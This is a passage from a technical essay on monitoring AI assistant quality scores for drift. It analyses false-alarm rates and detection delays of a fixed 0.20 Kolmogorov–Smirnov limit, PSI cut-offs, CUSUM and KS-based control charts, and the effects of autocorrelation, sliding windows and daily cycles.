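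P(D > d) ≈ 2 · exp(−2nd²)

With separate, independent windows, the run length is geometric, as it is for a Shewhart chart, and ARL0 is one divided by the probability of a false alarm in a single window. But *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* notes that detection rules generally have no closed-form expression for the average run length, so people use approximations.

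The right-hand side is also a strict upper bound. *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests*, a text on MIT's mathematics department site, gives this result as Massart's inequality, which holds for any distribution, continuous or not. The run lengths it implies are therefore guaranteed minimums under the two assumptions. For continuous data, Michael Stephens's finite-sample correction comes closer to the true value by replacing √n with √n + 0.12 + 0.11/√n. The figures below are original calculations from these formulas, not published results.

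| Window size n | Chance of a false alarm per window | ARL0 in windows | ARL0 with Stephens's correction | Limit that would give an ARL0 of 370 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 3.7% | 27 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 83 | 0.26% | 380 | 460 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.067% | 1,490 | 1,840 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 1 in 4.4 million | 4.4 million | 5.9 million | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | below 1 in 10³⁴ | over 10³⁴ | over 10³⁴ | 0.057 |

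If each day's responses form one window, a team that grades 30 responses a day gets a false alarm about once a week, and a team that grades 100 gets one about every four years. A team that grades 1,000 a day will almost never get one.

The rule matches the usual control-chart standard, an ARL0 of 370, only when the window holds about 83 observations, or about 80 with Stephens's correction. (A limit set literally at the mean of D plus three standard deviations, which gives an ARL0 of about 115, equals 0.20 at a window of 68.) For any other window size the limit with an ARL0 of 370 is

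d = 1.82 / √n

Control-chart theory supports 0.20 only for windows of about 83 observations. Increasing the window from 83 to 100 observations roughly quadruples the ARL0, and reducing it from 83 to 50 cuts the ARL0 by a factor of 14.

This matters even for a team that never changes its settings, because traffic varies. Suppose the customer-service assistant answers 100 graded questions on each weekday and 30 on each day of the weekend, and the team compares every day with the reference. Even if nothing is wrong with the assistant, the rule raises a false alarm about once every three weeks, and 99% of those alarms come on a Saturday or Sunday. Someone looking at the alarm log would reasonably conclude that weekend customers are different. Similarly, if a team applied the rule separately to each language or customer group, the smallest groups would appear to drift most.

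### What the rule misses when windows are large

The high limit that gives the 0.20 rule an ARL0 of 10³⁴ windows also makes it miss real changes. Suppose the true KS distance is 0.10, which for normal scores is a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The assistant's average has dropped from 70 to about 67.5. With 1,000 responses per window, the noise in D is only about 0.016, so a limit of 0.057 would catch this drop in more than 99% of windows. The 0.20 rule would catch it in fewer than one window in a hundred million.

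If the true distance is exactly 0.20, the chance of an alarm depends on the shape of the change. If a fifth of the responses start scoring zero and the rest stay the same, the gap is widest at a single point, and noise pushes the measured distance over the limit in about half of the windows. If the whole distribution shifts, the gap is nearly as wide over a range of scores. D is the largest measured gap, so noise at any of these scores can trigger an alarm, and the chance rises to about three-quarters. For this kind of shift, the chance is about 1% at a true distance of 0.15 and close to 100% at 0.25.

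The 0.20 rule works as a tolerance limit when each window has 1,000 observations, because it then distinguishes fairly well between true distances above and below 0.20. Sampling noise causes many of the alarms when each window has only 50.

### The same problem with PSI

Credit-risk statisticians have studied this problem for the Population Stability Index (PSI), a binned measure that may be the source of the 0.20 figure. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) simulated the conventional rule of rebuilding the model when the PSI reaches 0.25. They used ten equally likely bins, a known reference and a million simulated datasets for each setting. The true PSI was 0.10 in the "moderate shift" runs.

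| Window size | Rebuild signals with no shift | Rebuild signals with a moderate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.86% | 25.1% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

A bank with 50 borrowers in a portfolio would rebuild a sound model about one time in four. A bank with 500 would almost never react to the moderate shift, although it has ten times as much evidence. Small portfolios do occur in practice. Potgieter and colleagues cite the annual reports of three South African banks with portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

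PSI has a known correction. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If a window of size n and a reference sample of size m come from the same distribution over r bins, then for large samples

(nm / (n + m)) · PSI

follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. Its critical values are in any statistics textbook, so a team can pick a false-alarm rate and read off the PSI limit. With ten bins and a 5% rate, the limit is 0.338 when both samples hold 100 observations and 0.034 when both hold 1,000. A fixed cut-off of 0.20 has a 5% false-alarm rate only when each sample holds about 170.

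The chi-square approximation is less reliable at the low false-alarm rates that control charts require. For a window of 100, ten bins and a limit of 0.25, it predicts a false alarm in 0.3% of windows, about a third of the 0.86% that Potgieter and colleagues found by simulation. A team that wants an ARL0 in the hundreds with small windows would do better to simulate the limit. As the sample size n grows, PSI limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of KS limits, so a fixed PSI cut-off becomes inaccurate faster.

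For their remedy, Potgieter and colleagues start with the change a bank will tolerate, such as five percentage points in any risk category, and then calculate how large the statistic must be to give good evidence that the change exceeds that tolerance. Their limit therefore depends on both the tolerance and the sample size, unlike the fixed limit of 0.20.

### Watching many features at once

Few teams monitor a single number. A credit model may have dozens of inputs, and each of them gets its own KS distance and its own opportunity to raise a false alarm. If K independent features each have a false-alarm probability p per window, the chance that at least one alarm sounds is

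1 − (1 − p)^K

If 20 independent features each have an ARL0 of 370 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given window is 5.3%, and the joint ARL0 falls to 19 windows. A team that checks once a day would get a false alarm about every three weeks instead of about once a year. Correlation between the features reduces this effect, which disappears if all 20 are copies of the same feature.

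Each feature needs an ARL0 of about 7,400 to bring the joint ARL0 back to 370, which raises the KS limit from 1.82/√n to 2.19/√n. The limit then equals 0.20 at a window size of 120 instead of 83. With 20 features and windows of 50 observations, the fixed rule would raise a false alarm in more than half of all windows.

Dividing the false-alarm rate by the number of features is called the Bonferroni correction. Ba prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the features by p-value and applies a stricter threshold to the smallest p-values than to the largest. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not really drifted, and loses less power than Bonferroni when several features have drifted together. Ba tested it on 20 simulated features, five of which had drifted. Without any correction, 26% of the flags were false, against 4.8% with Benjamini–Hochberg.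 The 26% seems too high for this design, because 15 unchanged features tested at the 5% level should produce fewer than one false flag on average beside the five true ones, or about 11% of the flags. The size of the gain is therefore doubtful, although the ranking of the methods is standard.

The false discovery rate is also not a substitute for ARL0. When no feature has drifted, every flag is false, and a Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set at 5% raises at least one flag in 5% of windows, which gives an ARL0 of 20 windows. A team that wants an ARL0 of 370 has to set the procedure at 0.27%.

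Singh comes closest to testing the usual defaults under continuous monitoring. The experiment uses about 30,000 census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, the program draws a batch of between 50 and 500 records from the reference data, so every alarm is false. Singh repeats the simulation with five random seeds. PSI raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.2. The KS test raises one when its p-value is below 0.05, so the experiment doesn't test a KS limit of 0.20.

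| Batch size | PSI above 0.2: false-alarm days out of 30 | KS p-value below 0.05: false-alarm days out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fixed PSI cut-off goes from an alarm every day to none as the batch size grows sixfold, with no change in the data. The theory predicts this pattern for any fixed limit on a distance, though the details fit less well. At a batch size of 150, the chi-square approximation would give about 0.2 false-alarm days even if an alarm on any one of the 14 features counted, but Singh found 12. Nearly empty bins are a likely reason, because PSI takes the logarithm of a ratio of shares, which becomes very large in magnitude when a rare category is missing from a small batch.

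The KS test's false-alarm counts look a little too low. A single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, or about 15 if any of 14 independent features could trigger an alarm. Singh reports 0.4 at most. Tied values probably explain part of the gap, because the ordinary KS test raises too few alarms when many records share the same value, and several of the features are categories recoded as numbers. The analysis may also be faulty. The KS results with and without a Bonferroni correction are identical at every batch size, and Singh gives 0.05 divided by 14 as roughly 0.007 when it is 0.0036. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed distance cut-off depends heavily on batch size, but it is weak evidence that the KS test has a low false-alarm rate.

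Singh also injected drift by gradually raising everyone's age over ten days. The KS test first reacted after 7.4 days on average when the total rise was 5 years, and after 2 days when it was 20 years. PSI took 5.2 and 2.6 days, but at the batch size used it still gave false alarms on 1.6 days a month. Singh did not adjust the limits to give both methods the same false-alarm rate, so the delays don't show which is faster.

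### Detection delay compared with a CUSUM

For a fair comparison, the 0.20 rule and the CUSUM should have the same ARL0. From a control-chart point of view, the 0.20 rule works best with windows of 83 responses, where it gives one false alarm per 380 windows, or about 32,000 responses. Siegmund's approximation gives the threshold h at which a one-sided CUSUM has the same ARL0. For detecting a drop of half a standard deviation, the allowance k is 0.25 and h is 15.4. For a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation, k is 0.125 and h is 26.5.

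The table adds a third chart, which plots the average of each window of 83 and has a one-sided limit with the same ARL0. It helps to separate the delay added by using windows from the delay added by using the KS distance. The delays are original calculations that assume normal scores and a change that begins at the start of a window. Those for the KS rule come from a large-sample approximation and are accurate to within perhaps 10%.

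| Drop in the mean (standard deviations) | CUSUM tuned to that drop | Window averages, n = 83 | 0.20 KS rule, n = 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 responses | 86 | about 110 |
| 0.25 | 190 responses | 270 | about 700 |

For the larger drop, the rule needs about twice as many responses as the CUSUM, mostly because its window prevents any alarm before response 83. The first window usually triggers the alarm, since D exceeds 0.20 in about three windows out of four for this drop. If the assistant answers a few hundred questions a day, the difference is only hours and matters little.

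For the smaller drop, the true distance is 0.10, and a window of 83 crosses the limit only about 12% of the time. The rule then starts again with an empty window, although six or seven windows in a row with D around 0.14 would be strong evidence of a change. The CUSUM accumulates that evidence. The chart of window averages also discards it, but takes less than half as long as the KS rule to detect the drop, because the average is a more efficient summary than D when the change is a shift in a normal mean.

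If the limit stays at 0.20, larger windows make the detection delay for the half-sigma drop much longer. With 1,000 responses per window, the rule needs roughly 1,500 responses to detect a change that a CUSUM detects in 58.

Defenders of the KS distance can reply that the CUSUM relies on knowing the direction, size and shape of the drift, which teams rarely know in practice.

Not knowing the direction of the shift in advance delays detection only slightly. A two-sided CUSUM, which watches for rises as well as falls, needs about 64 responses to detect the half-sigma shift instead of 58, with the same overall ARL0. Guessing the wrong size adds a larger but still moderate delay. The chart tuned to a half-sigma shift detects the quarter-sigma drop in about 275 responses instead of 190, still far fewer than the 700.

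A CUSUM has to be designed for a particular shape of change. *On Phase II Monitoring of the Probability Distributions of Univariate Continuous Processes* (Mukherjee, 2016) includes an example in which observations are first spread evenly between 0 and 1, then shift to a bell-shaped Beta(5,5) distribution with the same mean of 0.5. A chart that compares ranks to detect a shift in location had an ARL0 of 1,000 observations but took an average of 4,377 to signal after the change, so the change made an alarm less likely. The true KS distance between the two distributions is 0.20, and the fixed rule with windows of 83 observations would signal in more than four out of five windows.

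This kind of change is realistic for an AI system. It would occur if an assistant's answers all became mediocre, with fewer failures and fewer excellent replies. In *The Repeated Two-Sample Rank (RTR) Procedure*, Fricker and Chang (2009) accept the same trade-off for their own chart. It can detect very general changes in a distribution, but they say this generality necessarily makes detection somewhat slower than with standard parametric methods.

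The reply justifies using the KS distance but not setting the threshold at 0.20. Mukherjee also mentions a process that changes from a normal distribution to a heavier-tailed one, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same mean and variance. The KS distance between the two is about 0.04. A chart that accumulates data can eventually detect such a change, but a rule that requires a distance of 0.20 in a single window will detect it only by chance. A team that sets the limit that high loses much of the benefit of choosing a general measure.

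### Control charts built on the KS distance

Statisticians have for years been building charts that combine the generality of the KS distance with a limit whose ARL0 is known. The chart in Bakir's *A Nonparametric Shewhart-Type Quality Control Chart for Monitoring Broad Changes* is the closest to the 0.20 rule. It compares each group of new observations with a reference sample, using a modified two-sample KS statistic. The modification lets users calculate the average run length exactly, for a given reference sample, from the binomial distribution, so they know the false-alarm rate for each limit.

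Mukherjee's chart also remembers earlier data. It works as follows:

1. Convert each new observation into its quantile in the reference sample, so that a score higher than 30% of the reference scores becomes 0.30. While the process is in control, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Pool the new quantiles with recent ones and use a one-sample KS test to check whether the pool is still evenly spread.
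3. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a limit h.
4. If the p-value is comfortably high, discard some of the oldest data, at most a fifth at a time, so that a long quiet period doesn't drown out a later change.

Mukherjee finds the limit h by simulation, because successive pools share most of their data and h therefore can't be set to one divided by the ARL0. The program draws uniform random numbers, runs the chart until it gives a false alarm, repeats this about 10,000 times, and adjusts h until the average run length reaches the target. The same simulations work for any continuous process with a large reference sample, since the quantiles have the same distribution whatever the distribution of the original data.

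A fixed limit on the p-value is equivalent to a limit on D that falls as the amount of data grows. If h were 0.001, the chart would signal when D reached about 0.28 with 50 pooled observations and about 0.09 with 500. It can therefore detect a large change quickly and a small one later.

In 2012, Ross and Adams published two charts that need no fixed window. One uses the KS test and the other the related Cramér–von Mises test, which measures the gap between two distribution functions across their whole range instead of only at its maximum. After each observation, each chart splits the data at every possible change point and compares the part before with the part after. It standardises each comparison for the sizes of the two parts, because a split that leaves only five observations on one side is likely to show a large gap by chance. The chart plots the largest standardised value. The limit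 for that value depends on the number of observations so far and the chosen ARL0, but not on the distribution of the data.

Another approach runs the KS comparison over a window of recent data. In *Sequential nonparametric tests for a change in distribution*, Madrid Padilla, Athey and colleagues (2016) designed a test of this kind to detect radiological anomalies, and they list ease of calibration as one of its advantages.

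In Mukherjee's comparisons, all with matched ARL0s, the KS-based chart did about as well as a CUSUM on medium and large shifts in a normal mean, and better than its competitors when the in-control distribution was strongly skewed or heavy-tailed. The fixed rule does much worse, which suggests that much of the delay in the table above comes from using a fixed limit and starting over with each window. The KS-based chart also detected changes in skewness and kurtosis that charts for the mean and variance mostly missed. In the Beta(5,5) case it needed 53 observations, against 61 for Ross and Adams's Cramér–von Mises chart.

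The KS chart did badly on changes in spread. When the in-control distribution was normal, charts designed for variance were clearly faster, and Mukherjee advises against the KS chart where a change in variance is the main worry and the data aren't highly skewed. Calibration can't fix this weakness because it comes from D itself. A team that worries about such changes needs a second chart for the spread, and has to divide the false-alarm rate it can tolerate between the two.

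## What autocorrelated inputs and outputs do to the threshold

All the run lengths so far assume that each response is an independent draw. Real traffic arrives in order, and a response often resembles the ones just before it. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by some number of steps, called the lag. The simplest model of it is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), which Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, writes as

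Y_t − μ = φ(Y_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t

Each value's deviation from the mean μ is a fraction φ of the previous value's deviation, plus an independent random disturbance ε_t. Values k steps apart have correlation φ^k, so with φ = 0.5 the correlation is 0.5 at one step, 0.25 at two and 0.125 at three.

A process can be autocorrelated without drifting. If μ, φ and the size of the disturbances stay the same, the long-run distribution of Y does too, and the process is in control. But the series stays above or below its mean for stretches at a time, and a window of 83 responses may include only a few of these stretches. The window can then look quite different from the reference even though the process hasn't changed.

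### Why AI traffic is autocorrelated

An assistant's responses are linked in several ways. One user may send a dozen requests in a row, and the turns of a conversation share a topic and a level of difficulty. The steps of an agent run share a task, and a mistake at step 3 can lower the score of every later step. A billing outage may bring two hundred versions of the same question within an hour. Traffic also follows daily and weekly cycles, for example with business customers during office hours and private customers in the evening.

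A team can measure the strength of these links in its own logs. Shuffling the responses in a window doesn't remove the effect of these links, because the KS distance depends on which responses are in the window together and ignores the order of their scores.

### What happens to Shewhart and CUSUM charts

Wieringa reports that if an engineer sets three-sigma limits on single observations using the true standard deviation of Y, positive autocorrelation makes the ARL0 longer than 370. The share of points outside the limits is still 0.27%, but those points come in clumps, so the average wait for the first one is longer.

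Positive autocorrelation causes extra false alarms when the engineer estimates the spread as if the data were independent. A common method estimates the spread from the differences between neighbouring points. Neighbours in a positively autocorrelated series are alike, so for an AR(1) series with coefficient φ, this method gives only √(1 − φ) times the true standard deviation. With φ = 0.5, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are actually at 2.1, and about one in-control point in 30 falls outside them instead of one in 370.

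Shewhart's method of estimating the spread within small groups has the same weakness, because it treats slow wandering between groups as a sign of trouble. This is useful if an engineer can remove the cause of the wandering, but a nuisance if the wandering is a permanent feature of the process. Wieringa reanalysed Shewhart's 204 insulation readings using charts that allow for serial correlation and reached different conclusions from Shewhart's.

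Averaging makes things worse. For a long run of AR(1) data, the variance of the average is

(σ_Y² / n) · (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. With φ = 0.5 this is three times the variance for independent data. The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is therefore n/3.

Pestana and Brilhante (2026), in *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification*, studied oil temperatures at a potato-chip factory, read every 15 seconds, with a correlation of 0.634 between neighbouring readings. They plotted the average of each group of eight readings on a Shewhart chart, arguing that this makes successive averages roughly independent. The chart signaled far too often to be usable, and they blamed messy data.

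Correlation within the groups may explain much of it. If the readings followed an AR(1) model, the average of eight would have a standard deviation about 1.8 times the value the usual formula gives, and about 10% of in-control averages would fall outside the limits. This would happen even if the groups were independent of each other.

A CUSUM adds up observations, so it has the same problem. In 1974 Johnson and Bagshaw worked out its run lengths for autocorrelated data by treating the sum as a continuous random walk. According to Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, Johnson and Bagshaw found that the ARL0 is approximately h² divided by a variance. For a chart with no allowance k, that variance is the long-run variance of the sum, which triples when φ = 0.5, so the ARL0 falls to about a third.

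With an allowance, autocorrelation reduces the ARL0 more, because the ARL0 then grows exponentially with 2kh divided by the same variance. For the one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, a rough calculation on this basis suggests that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the ARL0 by around 90% from its value of about 940 with independent data. Restoring it would require an h of 11 or more. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) reports that the ARL0 of a variant, the cumulative score chart, also falls as positive correlation rises.

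An engineer who knows about the correlation can design for it. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) gives tables for data that follow an AR(1) process plus random error. (An EWMA, or exponentially weighted moving average, is a running average that gives older observations less weight.) The random error matters for AI scores because an automatic grader adds noise. This noise lowers the correlation between consecutive scores but doesn't shorten the underlying runs of high or low values, so a team that checks only consecutive scores will underestimate the problem.

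### The KS distance under dependence

The noise in D is the same for every continuous distribution only if the observations are independent. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, showed what happens when they are not. Take the score below which a share u of in-control responses fall. In a window of n responses, the share below that score has variance

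u(1 − u)/n · (1 + Ψ(u))

where Ψ is zero for independent data and otherwise adds up the dependence at every lag. Since Ψ differs from one process to another, and from one u to another within the same process, no single table of critical values can serve them all.

In a simulation of 350 series of 2,500 dependent values, all drawn from the distribution under test, the usual KS test gave p-values that were much too small. The p-values were correct when the critical values were computed for that particular kind of dependence.

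In their simulated series, the values were uncorrelated but the size of the swings persisted, as in stock prices, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. An assistant could behave the same way, alternating between spells of very uneven answers and spells of steady ones around the same average, and an ordinary autocorrelation plot of its scores would not reveal the pattern. In the stock data, the estimated memory of the swings was 1,467 days, longer than the 1,256-day sample. A window has to cover several spells before its distribution is informative.

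Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, measured the errors of the two-sample KS test, the version closest to drift monitoring. Lanzante generated 10,000 months of daily AR(1) data at each correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and used as a benchmark a version of the test with critical values simulated for the right correlation. At the 5% level, the ordinary test gave false positives about 30 to 50% of the time at correlations that Lanzante considers common in physical data such as daily temperatures. On real daily temperatures from Central Park, comparing adjacent 20-year periods, the rate was about 25%.

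The usual simple correction in climate science is to replace n with n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the effective sample size for an average. Lanzante found that this overcorrects, so the test missed real differences in about 5 to 10% of the simulated cases and about 15% of the Central Park ones. It overcorrects because KS uses counts of the scores that fall below a point, and those counts are less strongly correlated than the scores themselves. Michael Weiss proposed a modified KS statistic for correlated data in 1978, but Lanzante says that neither this nor later work produced a general method that people could readily apply.

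### A correlation of 0.5 and a window of 83

With independent data and 83 responses per window, the 0.20 rule has an ARL0 of about 380 windows. Suppose instead that the scores follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5 and normal disturbances, and everything else stays the same.

Start at the median, where each response is either below (1) or not (0). For two normal scores with correlation ρ, the chance that both are below the median is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a relation that Chicheportiche and Bouchaud also use. If the scores were independent it would be 1/4, so the covariance of the two indicators is arcsin(ρ)/2π. Each indicator has a variance of 1/4, and dividing gives their correlation:

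(2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

For neighbours, with ρ = 0.5, that is exactly 1/3. At lags 2, 3 and 4 it is 0.161, 0.080 and 0.040. The variance of the share below the median therefore grows by a factor of

1 + 2 · (0.333 + 0.161 + 0.080 + 0.040 + …) ≈ 2.3

The 83 scores carry as much information about the median as 83/2.3, or 36, independent ones. (The climate scientists' formula would give 28.) Putting 36 in place of n in the false-alarm formula gives

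P(D > 0.20) ≈ 2 · exp(−2 · 36 · 0.20²) ≈ 11%

and an ARL0 of about 9 windows instead of 380.

This heuristic overstates how much autocorrelation increases false alarms. It applies the median's factor of 2.3 at every score, though the indicators are less correlated in the tails. It also doesn't account for how dependence makes the gaps at neighbouring scores rise and fall together, which gives D fewer separate chances to cross the limit. A closer large-sample calculation, using the correct variance at each score, gives a false alarm in about 5% of windows and an ARL0 of about 20. The gap at the median alone exceeds 0.20 in about 1.6% of windows, so the ARL0 cannot be much above 60.

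| Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size at the median | ARL0 by the heuristic, in windows | ARL0 by the closer calculation, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 380 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 77 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 9 | about 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which is hard to see on a plot, makes false alarms nearly four times as frequent. With a correlation of 0.5, the team could restore an ARL0 of about 370 by raising the limit to between 0.28 and 0.30, or by keeping the limit at 0.20 and enlarging the window to between 165 and 190 responses.

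When scores contain grader noise, the effective sample size can be much smaller than an estimate based only on the correlation between neighbouring scores. Suppose half of the variance in the scores is independent grader noise and the other half follows an AR(1) model with φ = 0.9. The correlation between neighbours is then 0.45. A team that assumed a plain AR(1) model with that correlation would estimate an effective sample size of 40, but calculating it from the actual correlations at all lags gives about 12.

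If a window consists of complete sessions of s responses each, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (s − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the indicators of any two responses in the same session. With ten responses per session and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 83 responses are worth about 22 independent ones. If the steps in an agent's run nearly always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is close to the number of runs, however many steps the team has graded.

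Without using the models, a team can also cut a long stretch of in-control data into consecutive windows of 83 observations and find the share below the median in each. For independent data, those shares have a standard deviation of 0.055. If the team finds 0.083 instead, the variance is 2.3 times what it would be under independence. NannyML's method sets limits from the variation between chunks of reference data, so the limits automatically account for this kind of dependence, as long as the chunks are consecutive stretches of traffic and not random samples.

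### Overlapping windows

Many monitors use a sliding window, in which each new response replaces the oldest. Successive values of D are then strongly correlated even if the responses are independent. With a window of 83, two neighbouring windows share 82 responses.

The chance that D exceeds 0.20 at any given moment is still about 1 in 380, but the ARL0 is longer than 380 responses because the alarms come in clumps. An unusual set of responses stays in the window for a while, and D moves back and forth across the limit during that time. By an approximation from the theory of random processes, the average clump has about nine alarms, which gives an ARL0 of roughly 3,300 responses.

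That is much better than 380 and much worse than the 32,000 responses between false alarms with separate windows. Sliding the window tests many more stretches of data, including all those that straddle two separate windows, so it produces about ten times as many false-alarm episodes. Raising the limit from 0.20 to about 0.235 would restore the ARL0 to 32,000 responses.

A sliding window is a reasonable design because it can raise an alarm as soon as enough changed responses have come in, without waiting for the end of a batch. But its ARL0 is no longer one divided by the false-alarm probability at each position, so the team should set the limit by simulation, as Mukherjee did. If the responses are also autocorrelated, the simulation has to reproduce that autocorrelation. Without simulation, the team can still calculate the expected number of false alarms over N positions as N times the false-alarm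 probability at each position, whatever the dependence between them.

### Wider limits, simulated limits and thinning

The simplest remedy is to widen the limit until the ARL0 is acceptable, but this slows detection. With a correlation of 0.5 and a limit of 0.28, a half-sigma drop would trigger an alarm in perhaps one window in four, compared with three in four for independent scores and a limit of 0.20. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because 83 correlated responses contain less information than 83 independent ones.

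Lanzante recommends simulated critical values and supplies them for correlations up to 0.95. They are useful for single comparisons but stop at the 99th percentile, which corresponds to an ARL0 of only 100 windows. Lanzante's simulations also use an AR(1) process, so a team with session effects or grader noise would need its own simulation.

The block bootstrap avoids choosing a model. It builds artificial series by joining blocks of consecutive observations drawn with replacement from the real data. Each block keeps the dependence between neighbouring observations. In *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) developed a version that tests whether one autocorrelated series comes from a given family of distributions, such as the normal. They ran it 10,000 times in each setting. The table shows how often it wrongly rejected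 the normal family when the data were normal and the nominal rate was 5%.

| AR(1) coefficient φ | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.383 | 5.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.707 | 7.3% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.924 | 17.1% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

Chandy and colleagues recommend the method for moderate dependence when n is at least 400, several times the window size at which 0.20 makes sense as a control limit. The method is also less accurate in relative terms at the error rates control charts need, which are well below 5%. With φ = 0.707 and n = 100, the test had a true error rate of 1.58% at the nominal 1% level, which would reduce ARL0 from the intended 100 to 63.

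Block length is also hard to choose. Short blocks break up the dependence, while long ones leave too few distinct blocks to draw from. An automatic method for choosing the length sometimes picked blocks longer than the whole sample. The test also handles only one sample, and Chandy and colleagues leave the two-sample version, which drift monitoring needs, to future work. A team with a long in-control record could still draw blocks from it to build artificial windows and see how D varies among them.

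Thinning means keeping only responses far enough apart to be nearly independent. Keeping every third response reduces the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.125, which makes the standard formulas roughly right. But thinning always discards some information. Here it leaves only 28 of the 83 responses, with an effective sample size of about 23, compared with 36 for all 83.

That objection is much weaker when a team grades only a sample of its traffic anyway. Grading one response from each of 83 sessions takes as much work as grading every response in eight or nine sessions, and gives much more information about the system as a whole. The team should choose the response at random within each session, so that the sample can include failures that appear only late in a conversation, and must sample the reference the same way. One response per session gives a short session as much weight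 as a long one, so the monitored distribution is no longer that of all responses.

### Charts on residuals

In 1988 Alwan and Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model to autocorrelated data and monitoring the residuals, the differences between the observations and the model's forecasts. They plot the residuals on a special-cause chart and the fitted values on a common-cause chart. If the model is correct, the residuals are independent while the process is in control, so the standard run lengths apply again.

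The weakness appears after a change. Suppose the mean of an AR(1) series moves by δ standard deviations of Y. The first residual after the change contains the whole shift. From then on, the forecast uses observations that have already shifted, so it follows the series to its new level and only a fraction 1 − φ of the shift remains in the residuals. Relative to the residuals' own standard deviation, the lasting shift is

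δ · √((1 − φ)/(1 + φ))

For φ = 0.5 this is 0.58δ, and for φ = 0.9 it is 0.23δ.

By Wieringa's formulas, a Shewhart chart with an ARL0 of 370 detects a one-sigma shift in independent data after 44 observations on average. With φ = 0.9, a chart of the residuals takes about 220. Autocorrelation also slows EWMA charts, which accumulate evidence across observations. In Chin and Apley's simulations, the best EWMA chart of residuals detected a small shift after 28 observations on average when φ = 0, and after 354 for a shift of the same nominal size when φ = 0.9. Both charts had an ARL0 of about 500, so at φ = 0.9 the average time to detect the shift was only about 30% shorter than the average time to a false alarm.

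When φ is positive, as it usually is, Wieringa found that a Shewhart chart of the original observations with adjusted limits works better than the residual chart. At φ = 0.3 or 0.6, it performs almost as well as a chart of independent data. Wieringa also proposed modifying the residual chart by adding φ times a running estimate of the current mean back to the residual, which preserves more of the shift. At φ = 0.9, the modified chart detected a one-sigma shift after 67 observations in its best setting.

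Lu and Reynolds (2001), in *Cusum charts for monitoring an autocorrelated process*, similarly found that a CUSUM of the original observations did as well as a CUSUM of the residuals unless the autocorrelation was high and the shift was large. Residuals should do best on large shifts, because the first residual after the shift carries the change at full size. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compared Alwan and Roberts's charts with the traditional ones and found that the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts was quite robust to correlation.

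*Assignable causes and autocorrelation* points out that how a fault enters the system also matters. In some processes, the effect of a fault carries over from one observation to the next, just as ordinary disturbances do. If a faulty update makes each step of an agent run slightly worse, and errors carry over from step to step, the fault acts on the disturbances ε. The residuals then keep the whole shift, while the mean score moves gradually until it has changed by 1/(1 − φ) times that shift. If the update instead lowers every score by the same amount, the residuals lose most of the change.

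Some changes hardly show up in residuals. *Detecting changes in autoregressive processes* found that decreases in the time-series parameters are practically impossible to detect with standard charts. Modelling errors are a further risk. Chin and Apley note that many earlier papers consider sensitivity to them one of the most serious shortcomings of charts for autocorrelated data.

A 0.20 limit also means something different for residuals. A half-sigma drop in the assistant's scores has a KS distance of 0.20, but in the residuals of an AR(1) model the same drop has a lasting distance of 0.12 if φ = 0.5 and 0.05 if φ = 0.9. A team that switched to residuals and kept the 0.20 limit would have fewer false alarms but would miss most of the drifts the rule was meant to catch. If 0.20 represents a tolerable amount of change in the scores, the team has to measure it on the scores.

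### Daily and weekly cycles

Regular cycles need a different remedy because a team can predict them. Suppose the assistant's scores average 72.5 by day and 67.5 at night, each with a standard deviation of 10, and traffic is equal. A reference sample drawn from the whole day mixes the two, so the true KS distance between night scores and the reference is about 0.10 even when the assistant is working exactly as it did at launch. With windows of 83 scores, about 12% of night windows exceed 0.20 and raise a false alarm.

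One solution is to make each window cover a complete cycle, so that it has the same mix of day and night as the reference. The team then has to wait a full day, or a full week for weekly cycles, before each comparison. The other solution is to compare each window only with reference data from the same hour of the week, such as Tuesday at 3 a.m. with earlier Tuesdays at 3 a.m. This keeps detection fast but shrinks the reference. A sample of 10,000 scores split over the 168 hours of the week leaves about 60 for each hour, and a reference that small adds considerable noise to D.

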